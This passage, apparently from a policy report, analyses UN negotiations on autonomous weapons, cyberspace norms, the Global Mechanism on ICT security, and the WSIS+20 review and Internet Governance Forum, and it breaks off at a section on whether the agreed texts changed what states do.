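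Among autonomous weapons, the closest equivalent to blinding lasers is those that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law. Hardly any government says it wants such weapons. The laser precedent suggests that a protocol limited to them is achievable, though it would leave most autonomous weapons lawful. The September report from the 2026 talks is still weaker than the 1995 laser protocol, because it rules out only the use of these weapons, while the protocol bans both use and transfer of blinding lasers.

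## What have the UN cyber norms groups agreed?

Governments have had a list of standards for their conduct in cyberspace since 2015, eleven years before the CCW expert group agreed on its standards for autonomous weapons. Other UN groups drew up the cyberspace list under the same consensus rule. Their successors have explained it, repeated it and built institutions around it, but have not added any norms.

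Diplomats call the subject ICT (information and communications technologies) security. States have discussed it in six expert groups since 2004 and two open-ended working groups since 2019, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*.

| Group | Members | Agreed report? | Most important addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| First GGE, 2004–2005 | 15 | No | None |
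| Second GGE, 2009–2010 | 15 | Yes | A call for talks on norms and confidence-building |
| Third GGE, 2012–2013 | 15 | Yes | International law applies to cyberspace |
| Fourth GGE, 2014–2015 | 20 | Yes | Eleven voluntary norms |
| Fifth GGE, 2016–2017 | 25 | No | None |
| First OEWG, 2019–2021 | All UN members | Yes | Every UN member could negotiate, and accepted the earlier results |
| Sixth GGE, 2019–2021 | 25 | Yes | Guidance on each norm, and IHL mentioned by name |
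| Second OEWG, 2021–2025 | All UN members | Yes | A permanent UN body |

The first group failed partly because Russia wanted to discuss hostile information as well as attacks on networks, and the United States did not. The second group produced a short report that mostly recommended more talks.

### One sentence in 2013

The third group concluded that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to what states do with ICTs. The second open-ended group's final report (UN, 2025) repeats a later version of this conclusion, in which the law is "applicable and essential to maintaining peace, security and stability".

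Before 2013, a government could argue that cyberspace was too new for existing rules to cover. After that, governments argued about how the rules apply. For instance, the UN Charter forbids the use of force, but the group did not say whether wiping a bank's computers counts as force. The group's 2013 conclusion is an agreed description, on the third rung of the ladder, because it created no new duty.

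It also contained a small package deal. Western governments got confirmation that existing law was enough to start from. Russia and China got a statement that sovereignty covers a state's ICT activities and the networks on its territory, which they could cite when defending control over their own internet.

### The eleven norms

Two years later, the fourth group recommended that states should:

- (a) cooperate to make ICTs more secure and prevent harmful practices;
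- (b) weigh all the relevant information after an incident, including how hard it is to identify the attacker;
- (c) not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts;
- (d) consider how to share information and prosecute criminal and terrorist use of ICTs;
- (e) respect human rights online, including privacy;
- (f) not unlawfully damage critical infrastructure;
- (g) protect their own critical infrastructure;
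- (h) respond to appropriate requests for help when another state's infrastructure is under attack;
- (i) take reasonable steps to secure supply chains and try to stop malicious tools from spreading;
- (j) encourage responsible reporting of software vulnerabilities;
- (k) not attack another state's computer emergency teams, or use their own teams for attacks.

That December the General Assembly called on all 193 member states to be guided by the report, which 20 experts had written. Only (c), (f) and (k) of its norms are prohibitions.

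Norm (f) matters most in a crisis. Its full wording, which the UN report of 2025 reproduces, asks states not to carry out or "knowingly support" operations that breach their international obligations and deliberately damage critical infrastructure or disrupt the services it provides. "Knowingly support" extends the norm to hackers whom a government helps, if someone can prove the help. But the norm covers only operations that breach existing obligations, which greatly limits what it adds. It does not apply to lawful operations, such as a wartime attack on a power station that serves a military base, and the law already forbids unlawful ones.

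The norm has other gaps. Nobody has defined "critical infrastructure", and the 2025 report leaves each state to designate its own. Malware can also sit in a power grid without damaging or impairing anything until someone triggers it. The United States raised the problem of such "pre-positioning" in 2025, but the final report omitted it for lack of consensus, according to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*.

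Norm (c) asks a government not to let anyone "knowingly" use ICTs on its soil to commit what the text calls "internationally wrongful acts", so it applies only where the government is aware of them. The word "knowingly" excuses a government that has noticed nothing, which gives it a reason not to look. "Internationally wrongful acts" is a legal term for conduct that is attributable to a state and breaches its obligations. Read literally, the norm doesn't cover ransomware gangs working for themselves, which many governments would most like their neighbours to deal with. The wording resembles a 1949 judgment in which the International Court of Justice held that states have a legal duty not to knowingly let their territory be used against the rights of other states. The experts thus listed as voluntary something the court had treated as binding. It is harder for a government to plead ignorance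 once it has been notified, and in 2021 the sixth group added that a government notified in good faith should take reasonable and feasible steps to deal with the problem.

Norm (k), which protects the emergency teams that repair networks after attacks, is the exception. It does not refer to existing obligations, so it covers operations against these teams that might otherwise be lawful. Governments probably found this easy to accept, because they all rely on such teams and few gain much from attacking them.

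### The breakdown of 2017

The fifth group tried to spell out what the 2013 conclusion meant. Western experts wanted the report to confirm that the right of self-defence against an armed attack, international humanitarian law and the law on countermeasures all apply to cyberspace. Countermeasures are otherwise unlawful steps that a state may take to make another state stop breaking international law.

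Cuba's expert publicly objected that this would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations and give powerful states a legal excuse for punishing others. Russia and China had similar objections. The fear had some basis, because it is often hard to prove who carried out a cyberattack, and a state with a large arsenal could claim self-defence against a country it had wrongly blamed. The American expert, Michele Markoff, replied that governments unwilling to affirm these rules seemed to want no limits on their actions. Leaving IHL out protects nobody, because it limits what armies may do whether or not anyone approves of the war.

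The fifth group ended in June 2017 without a report, although on paper it had little left to agree on. All the states involved had accepted that the UN Charter applies, and the Charter contains the right of self-defence. The 2015 report had even listed the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction, which come from international humanitarian law, without naming that law. It had referred just as indirectly to self-defence. This constructive ambiguity worked until some experts tried to remove it.

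### Two groups at once

In 2018 Russia proposed an open-ended group for all UN members, and the United States proposed another expert group. The General Assembly approved both by vote, so two bodies worked on nearly the same questions for two years.

Both groups reached agreement in the spring of 2021. Rivalry may have helped, since each camp had sponsored one of the groups and would have left the subject to the other if its own group had failed. The open-ended group finished first, in March. Its main achievement was that all UN members could help negotiate a text endorsing the earlier results. It moved the contested proposals, including new binding obligations, into a chair's summary that no state had to accept.

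The sixth expert group finished in May 2021 and mentioned international humanitarian law by name. It noted that this law "applies only in situations of armed conflict" and asked for more study of how and when its principles apply. It also added that recalling these principles "by no means legitimizes or encourages conflict", which addressed the objection Cuba had raised in 2017, though Cuba was no longer a member of the group.

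The Assembly created a second open-ended group on 31 December 2020, before the first had reported. Burhan Gafoor of Singapore chaired it through 11 sessions until July 2025.

### What the drafts of July 2025 lost

Gafoor's final report went through three drafts before its adoption on 11 July 2025. Digital Watch followed the changes and the objections:

| Subject | Earlier draft | Final report | Some of the states objecting |
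|---|---|---|---|
| When a cyber operation is a use of force | When its scale and effects match those of conventional force | No definition | Russia, Cuba, Iran |
| Peaceful use of ICTs | "Exclusively" peaceful | "Exclusively" removed | United States, Italy, Brazil |
| Critical infrastructure | Particular sectors named | No list of sectors | Russia |
| Checklist for carrying out the norms | Adopt it | Keep discussing it | Russia, Iran |
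| Ideas for new norms | Compile and circulate a list | Recommendation removed | United States, Canada, Netherlands |
| Thematic group on international law | One of three groups | No such group | United States, EU, China |

Objections in the cyber talks denied each side something it wanted, whereas those in the weapons talks of 2026 mostly removed things that one side wanted. The five-state example had a single scale of strictness and one least willing state, but the cyber talks have at least two scales. Russia, Cuba and Iran are reluctant to specify how existing law applies, while the United States and its allies are reluctant to write new law. Consensus allows only what both camps can accept, which can be very little even when every government wants more of something.

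The proposed group on international law was dropped, although the African Group, Egypt and Brazil wanted it. Digital Watch lists Russia among those who regretted its loss. The United States opposed the group because some states had said they would use it to pursue binding obligations. The EU said that separating law from the other subjects would produce incoherent results, and China thought the group would upset the balance between law and norms. Egypt reasonably replied that any recommendation would need consensus anyway.

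The report quotes the 2021 passage on IHL, records that states expressed views on it, and lists respect for human rights as a topic for discussion. Critics sometimes overstate the omissions, as Digital Watch does when it writes that human rights law and IHL found no place in the report. Some states asked for much more. In the UN's *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025), Australia regretted the missing language on human rights law and the deletion of a Red Cross resolution on protecting civilians, while Cuba warned against forcing IHL onto cyberspace.

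El Salvador complained about the removal of the list of critical sectors, which included health, energy and water, saying that everyone had accepted it a year earlier. As in the weapons talks, wording agreed one year could be dropped the next. The loss was smaller here, though, because the 2025 report reaffirms the earlier reports as a whole, and one of them still lists the sectors.

Most of what survived in the report repeats earlier reports by the groups. All but about a dozen of its 81 footnotes refer to those reports, and nine of its 18 recommendations are for states to continue discussing something. The newer passages mostly describe threats. For example, states noted that large language models have made malicious activity easier, and that AI systems and their training data need protection.

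The group extended one existing norm, norm (i) on malicious tools. Under it, states proposed steps to keep the trade in commercial hacking tools consistent with international law. China had objected that an earlier version blamed only non-state actors, so the final version also covers governments. It leaves out proposals for oversight of the trade.

### A permanent body

The second group's main creation was the Global Mechanism, the first permanent UN body for ICT security. Its official name is 25 words long because France wanted a reference to responsible state behaviour, while Russia and Iran preferred the title of the old working group. The General Assembly endorsed the arrangement in resolution 80/16, according to UNODA.

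The Mechanism works in five-year cycles. In each of the first four years, it holds a week-long plenary and a week of meetings for two thematic groups, one on specific security challenges and one on capacity-building, the UN's term for helping governments acquire skills and equipment. In the fifth year, a review conference can change how the Mechanism works. The conference does not decide whether the Mechanism continues, so opponents would now need consensus to close it.

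States had agreed on the decision rule in July 2024. Iran reiterated after the adoption that the Mechanism "would take all decisions based on the principle of consensus".

The agreement gave each camp something. Russia and its allies got the consensus rule and a single forum in which governments alone decide. Others got thematic groups, which they had insisted on because long speeches on broad agenda items leave little time for technical detail, as interface's *The new United Nations mechanism on cybersecurity* explains. Developing countries got the group on capacity-building, although the United States and Canada had opposed groups devoted to single issues. The United States had also rejected any operational role for the UN, but it allowed a UN web portal for cooperation and training. These concessions cost little, whereas a proposed UN fund, which would have required money, went back for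 further discussion.

Egypt said it joined to avoid "a vacuum or competitive initiatives". Most delegations had reason to fear a repeat of 2018. Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026), in *Cross-sectional analysis and conclusions*, also credit the method of the chair, Gafoor. He sent out guiding questions before each session and secured three annual reports before attempting the last one, so five years of work did not depend on a single evening.

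### Who may enter the room

Companies own most of the networks under discussion, and their engineers usually notice attacks first. Governments have argued for years over whether to let companies and other outside experts take part in the talks.

Chile and Canada coordinated a proposal supported by 42 states. Under it, a government objecting to an organization would have had to give detailed written reasons, which the UN would have published. If states could not reach consensus, they could have decided by majority vote. Russia, China, Iran, the African Group and the Arab Group wanted to keep the existing system, under which any state can object without explaining why.

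The final report stays close to the existing system for admitting organizations. Those that already have consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council only need to announce their interest. Any other applicant is admitted if no state objects. If a state does object, the chair consults for up to three months and can then propose admission "if there is consensus to do so". The objecting state is part of that consensus, so it can still block the applicant.

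States also promised to use objections "judiciously". EU Cyber Direct reports that in the first round they blocked 50 of 92 applicants, including many network operators and researchers with years of involvement. The chair's talks with the objecting governments changed nothing. Defenders of the procedure point out that everyone agreed to it, and Russia accuses some organizations of spreading propaganda. But states set no measurable standard for "judiciously", so a government that had blocked dozens of groups could still say it had kept the promise.

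### The first year

The Mechanism held its organizational session in March 2026 and elected Egriselda López of El Salvador as chair. Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism on ICT* (2026) reports that Russia did not oppose López but complained that nobody had authorized the silence procedure used to approve the candidacy beforehand. Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism on ICT* reports that the delegates left without agreeing on an agenda or on who would run the thematic groups.

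They resolved the first question in July, when the first plenary adopted agendas for 2026 and 2027. On the second, López named Australia and Egypt to lead the group on security challenges, and Malaysia and the Netherlands to lead the one on capacity-building. Some states, including Nicaragua and Venezuela, argued that all members should have chosen the leaders, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

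Delegations made 324 statements that week. The old disagreement over legally binding agreements continued, with Russia again pressing for them, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). López asked delegations not to turn consensus into "an endless negotiation over every word" of the plan for the thematic groups, according to the automatic transcript in the UN's *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). India offered to pay for the web portal because the UN is short of money. The chair circulated topics for the thematic groups at the end of August and guiding questions in November, and the groups were due to meet for the first time on 7 December 2026. In its first year, the Mechanism organized its work but agreed on nothing new about state conduct.

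EU Cyber Direct sees a risk in making the Mechanism permanent. The open-ended groups reached their agreements as their time ran out, but the Mechanism has no such deadline, and a review conference four years away may not put the same pressure on states to agree. Global Partners Digital (2026) worries that the consensus rule will slow progress and dilute ambition if states treat it as requiring unanimity.

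### A telephone list

The most practical result of the second open-ended group is a directory of national contact points. Russia proposed it, states agreed on its purposes in 2023, and the UN launched it on 9 May 2024. Governments can nominate diplomats and technical staff for other governments to contact during an incident.

If a hospital network in one country fails and the traffic seems to come from servers in another, the first government can look up its counterpart, describe what its engineers have found and ask for help. It can use this channel for the requests in norm (h) and the notifications under norm (c). The contact may also prevent escalation if the second government can show that criminals had hijacked the servers.

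More than 115 states had joined the UN's global directory of cyber points of contact by July 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Opening of the session* (2025). That left over a third of UN members outside it. The UN Secretariat sends a "ping" every six months to check that the contacts work, and it organized a simulation exercise in March 2025. States could not agree to adopt a standard message template, so they will keep discussing a voluntary one.

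Russia cites the directory as proof that consensus works. It shows that rival governments can build something useful when it demands little of them and doesn't commit them to answer in a particular way. However, a working list is only an output. A successful ping shows only that someone reads the messages when there is no crisis, and EU Cyber Direct describes turning the directory into a working tool for crisis communication as a task for the coming years.

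### A framework or a standstill?

On a favourable reading, the groups have built a framework that grows with each report and that no large power has formally renounced. The United States, Russia and China sat in all six expert groups and joined the consensus again in 2025. The American reservations that year concerned gender and development goals, not the norms. A government that claimed no law applies in cyberspace would have to disown reports it had accepted since 2013. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the second group's work showed that "collective action is still possible", according to IISD.

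The unfavourable reading is that agreement on conduct has not advanced since 2015, while institutions have multiplied. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, argues that technology and great-power rivalry have outpaced norm-making. Dominioni and Persi Paoli found that the dispute over whether to develop new rules or implement existing ones slowed the second group throughout, and that governments held back because they feared interference in their domestic affairs. EU Cyber Direct concludes that states moved this dispute into a permanent forum without settling it.

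The second reading is more accurate for rules of conduct. The 2021 guidance clarified several norms, and states have since agreed on eight global confidence-building measures, including the directory. But the list of norms hasn't changed since 2015, and states still disagree over the questions that kept the 2017 group from reaching consensus. Even the 2013 conclusion that international law applies to ICTs is less secure than its repetition suggests. After joining consensus in 2025, Russia rejected the "automatic and unconditional application" of existing international law to ICTs. It can hold both positions because states haven't agreed on what "applicable" means.

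The first reading is right about the forum itself. In 2018 the General Assembly could not agree on one body and voted for two. By 2025 the major powers had all accepted a single permanent body, even though relations between them were much worse. Voting would not obviously have produced better norms, since the 2018 votes gave each side the group it wanted and left the legal dispute unresolved.

### Why did cyber norms come first?

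Part of the answer is that the cyber talks began first. They were hardly faster, taking about eleven years from the first expert group to the norms, while the weapons talks took twelve years from the first informal meeting in 2014 to the elements of 2026. The weapons talks had also adopted some voluntary standards earlier, among the guiding principles of 2019.

The cyber groups also had an easier task, because nobody expected their norms to become law, whereas CCW delegations argued over wording that might later appear in a treaty. The norms explicitly do not "limit or prohibit action that is otherwise consistent with international law", so a reluctant state could accept them without giving anything up.

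Vague wording also helped states agree, and they risk less by accepting it in cyberspace than they would in arms control. A government that buys an autonomous weapon has to train soldiers with it and may parade it. Cyber operations are secret and easy to deny. This makes agreement easier to reach but less valuable, because a state can accept norm (f), interpret it loosely, and expect others to struggle to prove a breach.

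The effect of small membership is harder to judge. Neither Cuba nor Iran, two of the firmest objectors in later talks, belonged to the group that wrote the norms in 2015. In spring 2021, two groups were working on the same subject under the same rule, which allows a fairly close comparison. The group of 25 experts named IHL in its report, and the group open to all UN members did not. Yet a group of 25 had failed to agree in 2017, while the full membership reached agreement in both 2021 and 2025. Leaving out objectors seems to make a more specific text possible, but it also postpones their objections until the wider membership takes up the subject, as in 2025, when Cuba, Iran and Nicaragua were present to raise them.

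## What have the World Summit on the Information Society and the Internet Governance Forum produced?

The cyber groups discussed what states may do to one another's networks, while other UN talks have dealt with who runs the internet. Those other talks began at the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which met in Geneva in December 2003 and Tunis in November 2005 and led to reviews in 2015 and 2025. The summit's best-known product is the Internet Governance Forum (IGF).

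### The dispute over names and numbers

Every device on the internet needs a numerical address, and a name ending in .com or .fr has to lead to the right one. Names work everywhere only because they rely on a single master list of endings, called the root zone. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit, has coordinated the system since 1998. Until 2016 it did so under agreements with the US Department of Commerce, which had to approve changes to the root zone.

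In theory, the United States could have deleted a country's domain ending, such as .fr, from the internet's master list. It had not done so, and defenders of the US role feared that an intergovernmental body would be slower and friendlier to censors. Other governments replied that their economies would depend on a system in which only one government had a special say.

The Internet Governance Project, a Georgia Tech research group that favours governance by non-state bodies, says the summit began as a hostile reaction to internet self-governance. By its account, engineers and companies had built their own institutions between 1996 and 2000, and governments then tried to regain control through the UN.

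In Geneva, governments agreed on principles and a plan of action. They did not agree on how to pay for wider internet access or on who should govern the internet, as Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a former ICANN board member, recounts in CircleID's *WSIS+20*. They gave each question to a separate group. The governance group proposed a discussion forum open to companies and civil society but did not settle what role governments should play. In mid-2005 the United States announced that it would keep its role in the root zone. The European Union then surprised Washington by proposing a larger role for governments.

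The Tunis Agenda, which governments adopted by consensus that November, left ICANN and the American role in place. The dissatisfied governments got the IGF and a promise of "enhanced cooperation". This was supposed to enable governments, "on an equal footing, to carry out their roles and responsibilities" in internet public policy, but not in day-to-day technical matters that don't affect policy.

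Nobody defined what this cooperation would involve. Some governments took it to mean a new intergovernmental body, while others thought existing organizations only had to work together better. Nobody had the power to choose between these readings, so the status quo continued, and the United States, the state least willing to change it, gave up nothing it controlled.

The agenda's definition of internet governance was also a compromise. It covers rules that governments, companies and civil society develop "in their respective roles", a phrase governments can use to reserve public policy for themselves. The Internet Governance Project argues that nobody can separate these roles in practice, because private bodies already make public policy when they run the domain name system or moderate content.

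### What enhanced cooperation came to

Two working groups under the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development, which follows up the summit, tried to work out what "enhanced cooperation" required, the first in 2013 and 2014 and the second from 2016 to 2018. Both included companies and civil society as well as governments, and neither could agree on recommendations. At a telecommunications treaty conference in 2012, some governments also pressed for a larger role, and states ended up voting.

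Twenty years after the summit, the Internet Society and the Group of 77 (G77) and China still interpreted "enhanced cooperation" differently. In its comments on the 2025 review, the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes the internet's development, noted that the 2015 review had only recorded divergent views on how to implement such cooperation. It thought cooperation worked best from the bottom up, for instance through national forums. CADE's *G77 and China outline priorities for WSIS+20 review* reports that the G77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, wanted to formalize the commitment instead.

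By then the United States had ended its oversight role. In March 2014 the Department of Commerce announced that it would give up that role, on condition that no government or intergovernmental organization replaced it. People from companies, governments, civil society and the technical community worked out a plan through ICANN, and the department's contract with ICANN expired on 1 October 2016.

The biggest change in the matter that had divided the summit came from a US decision, not from negotiations at the UN. The UN talks may have helped by keeping the complaint under discussion for a decade. But the United States had planned an eventual handover since 1998, and Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance had made its special role harder to defend. It is difficult to say how much the summit added to those pressures.

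### Action lines and targets

The Geneva plan divided the work of digital development into eleven action lines, on subjects such as infrastructure, access to information and security. One line has eight subdivisions for uses such as health and farming. UN agencies coordinate each line. The plan also set ten targets for 2015, including connecting villages, schools and hospitals, and bringing information technology within reach of more than half the world's people.

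The World Summit's aims were voluntary, and no government promised to connect a set number of schools or to pay for connecting schools in other countries. A Digital Solidarity Fund, meant to collect voluntary contributions for poorer countries, closed in 2009. Internet use has grown greatly since the summit, though it might well have done so without it.

The action lines have been useful mainly for organizing work. Many governments drew on them when writing national digital strategies, according to the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), the text of the latest review. In that text, states asked the agencies for implementation road maps with possible targets and indicators, due in 2027. The plan was then 22 years old, and Payne and McDonald (2026), in *Twenty Years On*, call it surprising that no such road map existed before.

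### What the forum makes

The UN Secretary-General convenes the IGF, and an advisory group drawn from governments, companies, civil society and the technical community plans the programme. Under the Tunis Agenda, the forum discusses public policy about the internet but has no oversight function and cannot make binding decisions. It may make recommendations "where appropriate", but its participants have not negotiated any, partly because they have never settled who would have to agree to one.

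The Internet Governance Forum's written products are modest. After each annual meeting, the organizers publish short messages that summarize what people said on the main themes. Between meetings, volunteers in best practice forums spend about a year collecting examples on one subject, such as reducing spam or setting up the exchange points where local networks connect, and then publish a report. Other groups, called dynamic coalitions, form around a topic and can continue for years.

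The forum's format has also spread, though no state ordered this and no negotiated text required it. The UN General Assembly now counts more than 170 national, regional and youth forums, in a majority of member states. In a country with few specialists, the national forum may be the only place where the regulator, network operators and civil society groups regularly meet.

Attendance at the Internet Governance Forum has grown from well over a thousand people in Athens in 2006 to more than 6,000 in person in Kyoto in 2023, but funding has not grown to match. The secretariat has depended on voluntary donations, and each year's host country covers much of the meeting's cost.

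It is hard to find documented cases of an IGF discussion leading to a particular decision by a government or company, partly because of the forum's design. A regulator might hear about internet exchange points in a workshop and license one a year later, and nothing in the forum's records would connect the two. The difficulty of tracing influence also lets supporters credit the forum with almost anything its participants later did.

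The IGF's best-documented influence is on the UN's own texts. In June 2025, participants at the IGF in Norway discussed at length a first outline for that year's review. Kleinwächter reports that the comments collected there and elsewhere fed into the first full draft. The forum can therefore help shape a negotiation, although this one was partly about the forum itself.

### Is talking enough?

Supporters argue that the forum works because it has no outcome to negotiate. Diplomats can admit to being unsure when they have no text to defend, and governments have no draft from which to remove subjects they dislike. A state also cannot keep an organization out, though it can in the UN's new cyber body. Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025) reports that the Internet Society told the Assembly that the open and non-binding design helps connect high-level diplomacy with work on the ground.

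One objection to the IGF is that governments and companies can attend, agree that a problem is serious and change nothing. Even its supporters accept part of this. Kleinwächter thinks the IGF still has to prove that it can produce tangible outcomes that others can use. In the 2025 review, states called for "more substantive outcomes that can achieve greater impact" and asked UN agencies to take the forum's results into account, which suggests that the agencies were not already doing so routinely.

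Critics from developing countries complain instead that open participation favours those who can afford to attend. Global Partners Digital (2025) reports that members of the G77 saw a "governance deficit", with governments and industry in the global North increasingly shaping decisions that affect developing countries. A forum that makes no decisions cannot correct this deficit, but it also bears little of the blame, because companies, national parliaments and technical bodies make the decisions in question.

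The case for the Internet Governance Forum is good if the alternative is another negotiation like the one over enhanced cooperation. It is weaker for problems that require someone to stop doing something profitable. Network operators want their networks to connect, so they will copy a good method once they hear of it. A company that gains from collecting personal data already knows how to collect less, and hearing about better methods gives it little reason to do so.

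### Six months of drafts

The IGF's mandate used to expire unless states renewed it, which they did in 2010 and 2015, according to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*. Renewal came up again in the 20-year review. The ambassadors of Albania and Kenya led the talks and aimed for consensus, though a vote was possible.

The table compares the UN General Assembly's *WSIS+20 Zero Draft* of August 2025 with the second revision of 3 December and the text the Assembly adopted two weeks later as resolution 80/173.

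| Subject | August draft | Draft of 3 December | Adopted on 17 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGF's status | Permanent | Permanent, with a UN secretariat and appropriate staff | Same as 3 December |
| IGF's funding | Secretary-General to make proposals | Proposal due by September 2026, mixing core UN money and donations | Proposal due by September 2026, with no mention of the mix |
| Governments' role in the IGF | Broader participation | Broader participation | A dialogue among governments "with the participation of all stakeholders" |
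| Money for digital development | No task force | Secretary-General to consider a task force involving all stakeholders | Internal task force led by a UN agency |
| UN's existing approach to AI governance | Reaffirmed | Reaffirmed | Noted |
| AI training for officials | Secretary-General to launch a fellowship | UN agencies' AI working group to launch it | Same group to find gaps and fill them, including through a fellowship |
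| State-controlled internet models | Rejected | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| People whose safety matters | Journalists, whistleblowers, human rights defenders and others | Journalists, human rights defenders and others | Journalists and others |

Every draft included a permanent IGF. In October the United States returned the August draft with a "reserve" on all 22 paragraphs about AI and internet governance, including the decision on permanence. A reserve keeps a state's position open without rejecting the text. Kleinwächter reports that nobody was challenging the permanent forum by the final negotiations, so its supporters got everything they had asked for on this point by consensus.

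As with the permanent cyber body, supporters no longer have to win renewals, and the forum continues unless the Assembly decides to close it.

The plan for a dialogue among governments at the IGF appeared very late in the drafting. According to Kleinwächter, some developing countries, Russia and others wanted a governmental track inside the forum that could negotiate recommendations. The forum's supporters refused because they thought it would turn the IGF into an ordinary UN meeting. The UN General Assembly's *WSIS+20 Rev3* (2025), dated 11 December, suggested only that the forum consider a "segment" for dialogue between governments and others. In the fourth revision, two days later, the forum was to work to establish a segment for dialogue among governments, "open to" everyone else.

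The final text dropped "segment" and replaced "open to" with "with". Governments could hold a meeting that is open to others and still ignore them, but that is harder to do in a dialogue with the participation of all. The wording is still ambiguous enough for the Internet Governance Project to describe the result as a governmental track. This time, though, the forum's organizers will have to interpret the phrase when they schedule the session and decide who speaks.

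The G77 and China treated a financing task force as a non-negotiable demand, while the United States, the European Union and Britain opposed an independent new institution. The UN General Assembly's first revision, dated 7 November, invited the Secretary-General to consider a task force that would include development banks and report to the Assembly in 2026. The final text instead invites the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, to set up an internal task force "within existing resources", and so without new money, that reports to a lower body in 2027. It should make concrete recommendations and monitor financial commitments, which the November version did not ask for. Kleinwächter calls the compromise reasonable but very weak, since the ITU has been analysing financing gaps for more than 30 years.

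Most of the changes to the text on AI were to verbs. Until 11 December the drafts reaffirmed the approach in the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments the Assembly adopted in 2024, and welcomed the work on a new UN scientific panel on AI. By 13 December both verbs had become "note". The United States had asked for "recall" and "acknowledge" in October, so it probably influenced the change. A paragraph in the AI section of the August draft had also acknowledged concerns about AI's effects on jobs, human rights and the reliability of information. It had been removed by November, though milder passages on jobs and energy use remained elsewhere.

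Some late changes strengthened the text. It called the IGF "a unique platform" in August and later "the primary multi-stakeholder platform" for discussing internet governance. The draft of 11 December had reduced the request for an AI fellowship to an encouragement, but the wording later became firmer again.

### A consensus that almost failed

Governments began going through the text line by line on 9 December, without companies or civil society in the room. By Kleinwächter's account, most of the 127 paragraphs were in brackets within two days. The ambassadors circulated a new version under a silence procedure, but a handful of governments broke the silence and challenged 55 paragraphs. The United States declared that it could not support the document and hinted that it would call for a vote. After another version failed over the weekend, the president of the General Assembly produced a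 compromise overnight.

In the meantime, American technology organizations asked the State Department in a letter to keep supporting the IGF. On 17 December the United States spoke last and did not ask for a vote. The letter may have helped, but the United States also had little to gain from a vote it would very probably have lost.

Countries raised conflicting complaints at the adoption, according to Digital Watch's account of the session. The G77 and China thought the passage against unilateral sanctions was too weak, while the United States and Ukraine defended sanctions as legitimate. The bloc also regretted the absence of the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which richer countries should do more because they have greater means. India wanted more on finance and technology transfer. Saudi Arabia and Nigeria entered reservations or their own interpretations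 on sexual and reproductive health. Argentina distanced itself from the references to gender and disinformation. India, Israel, Iran and the G77 criticized how the final stage had been run.

The United States opposed the references to the Global Digital Compact and the AI panel despite the softer verbs. In October it had proposed a sentence reaffirming the compact's language on internet governance. The final text contains almost exactly that language, without attributing it to the compact.

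Iran objected that the IGF had become a substitute for enhanced cooperation, which remained undefined. It also said it was not committed to anything in the document that contradicted its national laws or priorities, and it singled out paragraph 76, where states stress the importance of refraining from internet shutdowns. As in the cyber talks, Iran needed only a short speech to opt out of language it was unwilling to accept.

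### Four readings of the result

The Internet Society's *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF* (Rosas, 2025) calls the review "a significant victory" that lets the forum plan for the long term. The society has a stake in the result because it funds many of the national forums, but the ability to plan ahead is a real gain.

The Internet Governance Project was less impressed, and responded to ten more years of WSIS with "Yawn". In a paper it circulated at the IGF, it had proposed ending the WSIS process and making the forum independent of the UN. Instead, the forum is now firmly inside the UN's bureaucracy. The project thinks the governmental dialogue could work if governments bring their positions to the other participants for discussion. It doubts that anyone can yet tell whether the forum will make the UN more open or the UN will make internet governance more governmental.

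In Bot Populi's *The road from WSIS to WSIS+20*, IT for Change, an Indian research and campaign group, criticises the text for lacking a precautionary approach to technology, any method for curbing corporate power, and public money for poorer countries. It also complains that the passage on digital public goods, such as open-source software, lacks even a minor reference to doing no harm. The November draft of that passage included the words "do no harm", but they were later removed.

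Payne and McDonald of Global Partners Digital take a middle position. They call the outcome on internet governance a "defensive success" that kept states from centralizing authority but made little substantive progress beyond that. Kleinwächter similarly describes the text as "the lowest level, where adversaries could agree", and thinks its weakness kept the process going. As evidence of progress, he counts 51 references to stakeholders or the multistakeholder approach, up from 19 in 2015 and 22 in 2005. Non-governmental stakeholders were not allowed into the final negotiations, even as silent observers.

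These assessments differ mostly in the standard they use. IT for Change is right that governments did very little to change who makes decisions about the internet or who pays to extend it. The Internet Society is also right that a forum many governments and companies find useful survived a hostile year. The complaint about least-common-denominator outcomes fits the passages on money and AI much better than it fits the IGF.

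Permanent status does not guarantee the IGF's funding, however. The UN Secretariat estimated that carrying out the resolution would cost an additional $1,429,100, most of it for the department that hosts the IGF's secretariat, including six posts. It warned that this depended on the UN having enough cash. Weeks later, according to Payne and McDonald, the United States withdrew from 66 international bodies, including that department.

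## Have the agreed texts changed what states do?

A text has an effect only if some government behaves differently than it would have without the text. This is different from compliance. Suppose a state would attack ten foreign power grids a year without a norm against it, but attacks only seven because of the norm. The state breaks the norm seven times, yet the norm has prevented three attacks. A second state that never wanted to attack a power grid complies fully, but the norm hasn't changed its behavior.

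Nobody can observe what states would have done without the cyber norms. Researchers would normally estimate this from states that a norm does not cover, but the General Assembly endorsed these norms for all 193 members at once, which left no such group. What states actually do is often hidden too, because governments rarely admit to their cyber operations, let alone to the ones they called off. According to Interface's *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations*, it remains unclear how far states with advanced offensive programmes even try to comply with international law.

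States also tend to agree to what they already do. Pawlak (2026), in *A UN Effect?*, calls this "alignment", in which the states that shape an international norm base it on their own practice. Other states may then copy the norm or adapt it to their circumstances, but they are evidence of an effect only if they change what they do.

### Attacks on power and heat

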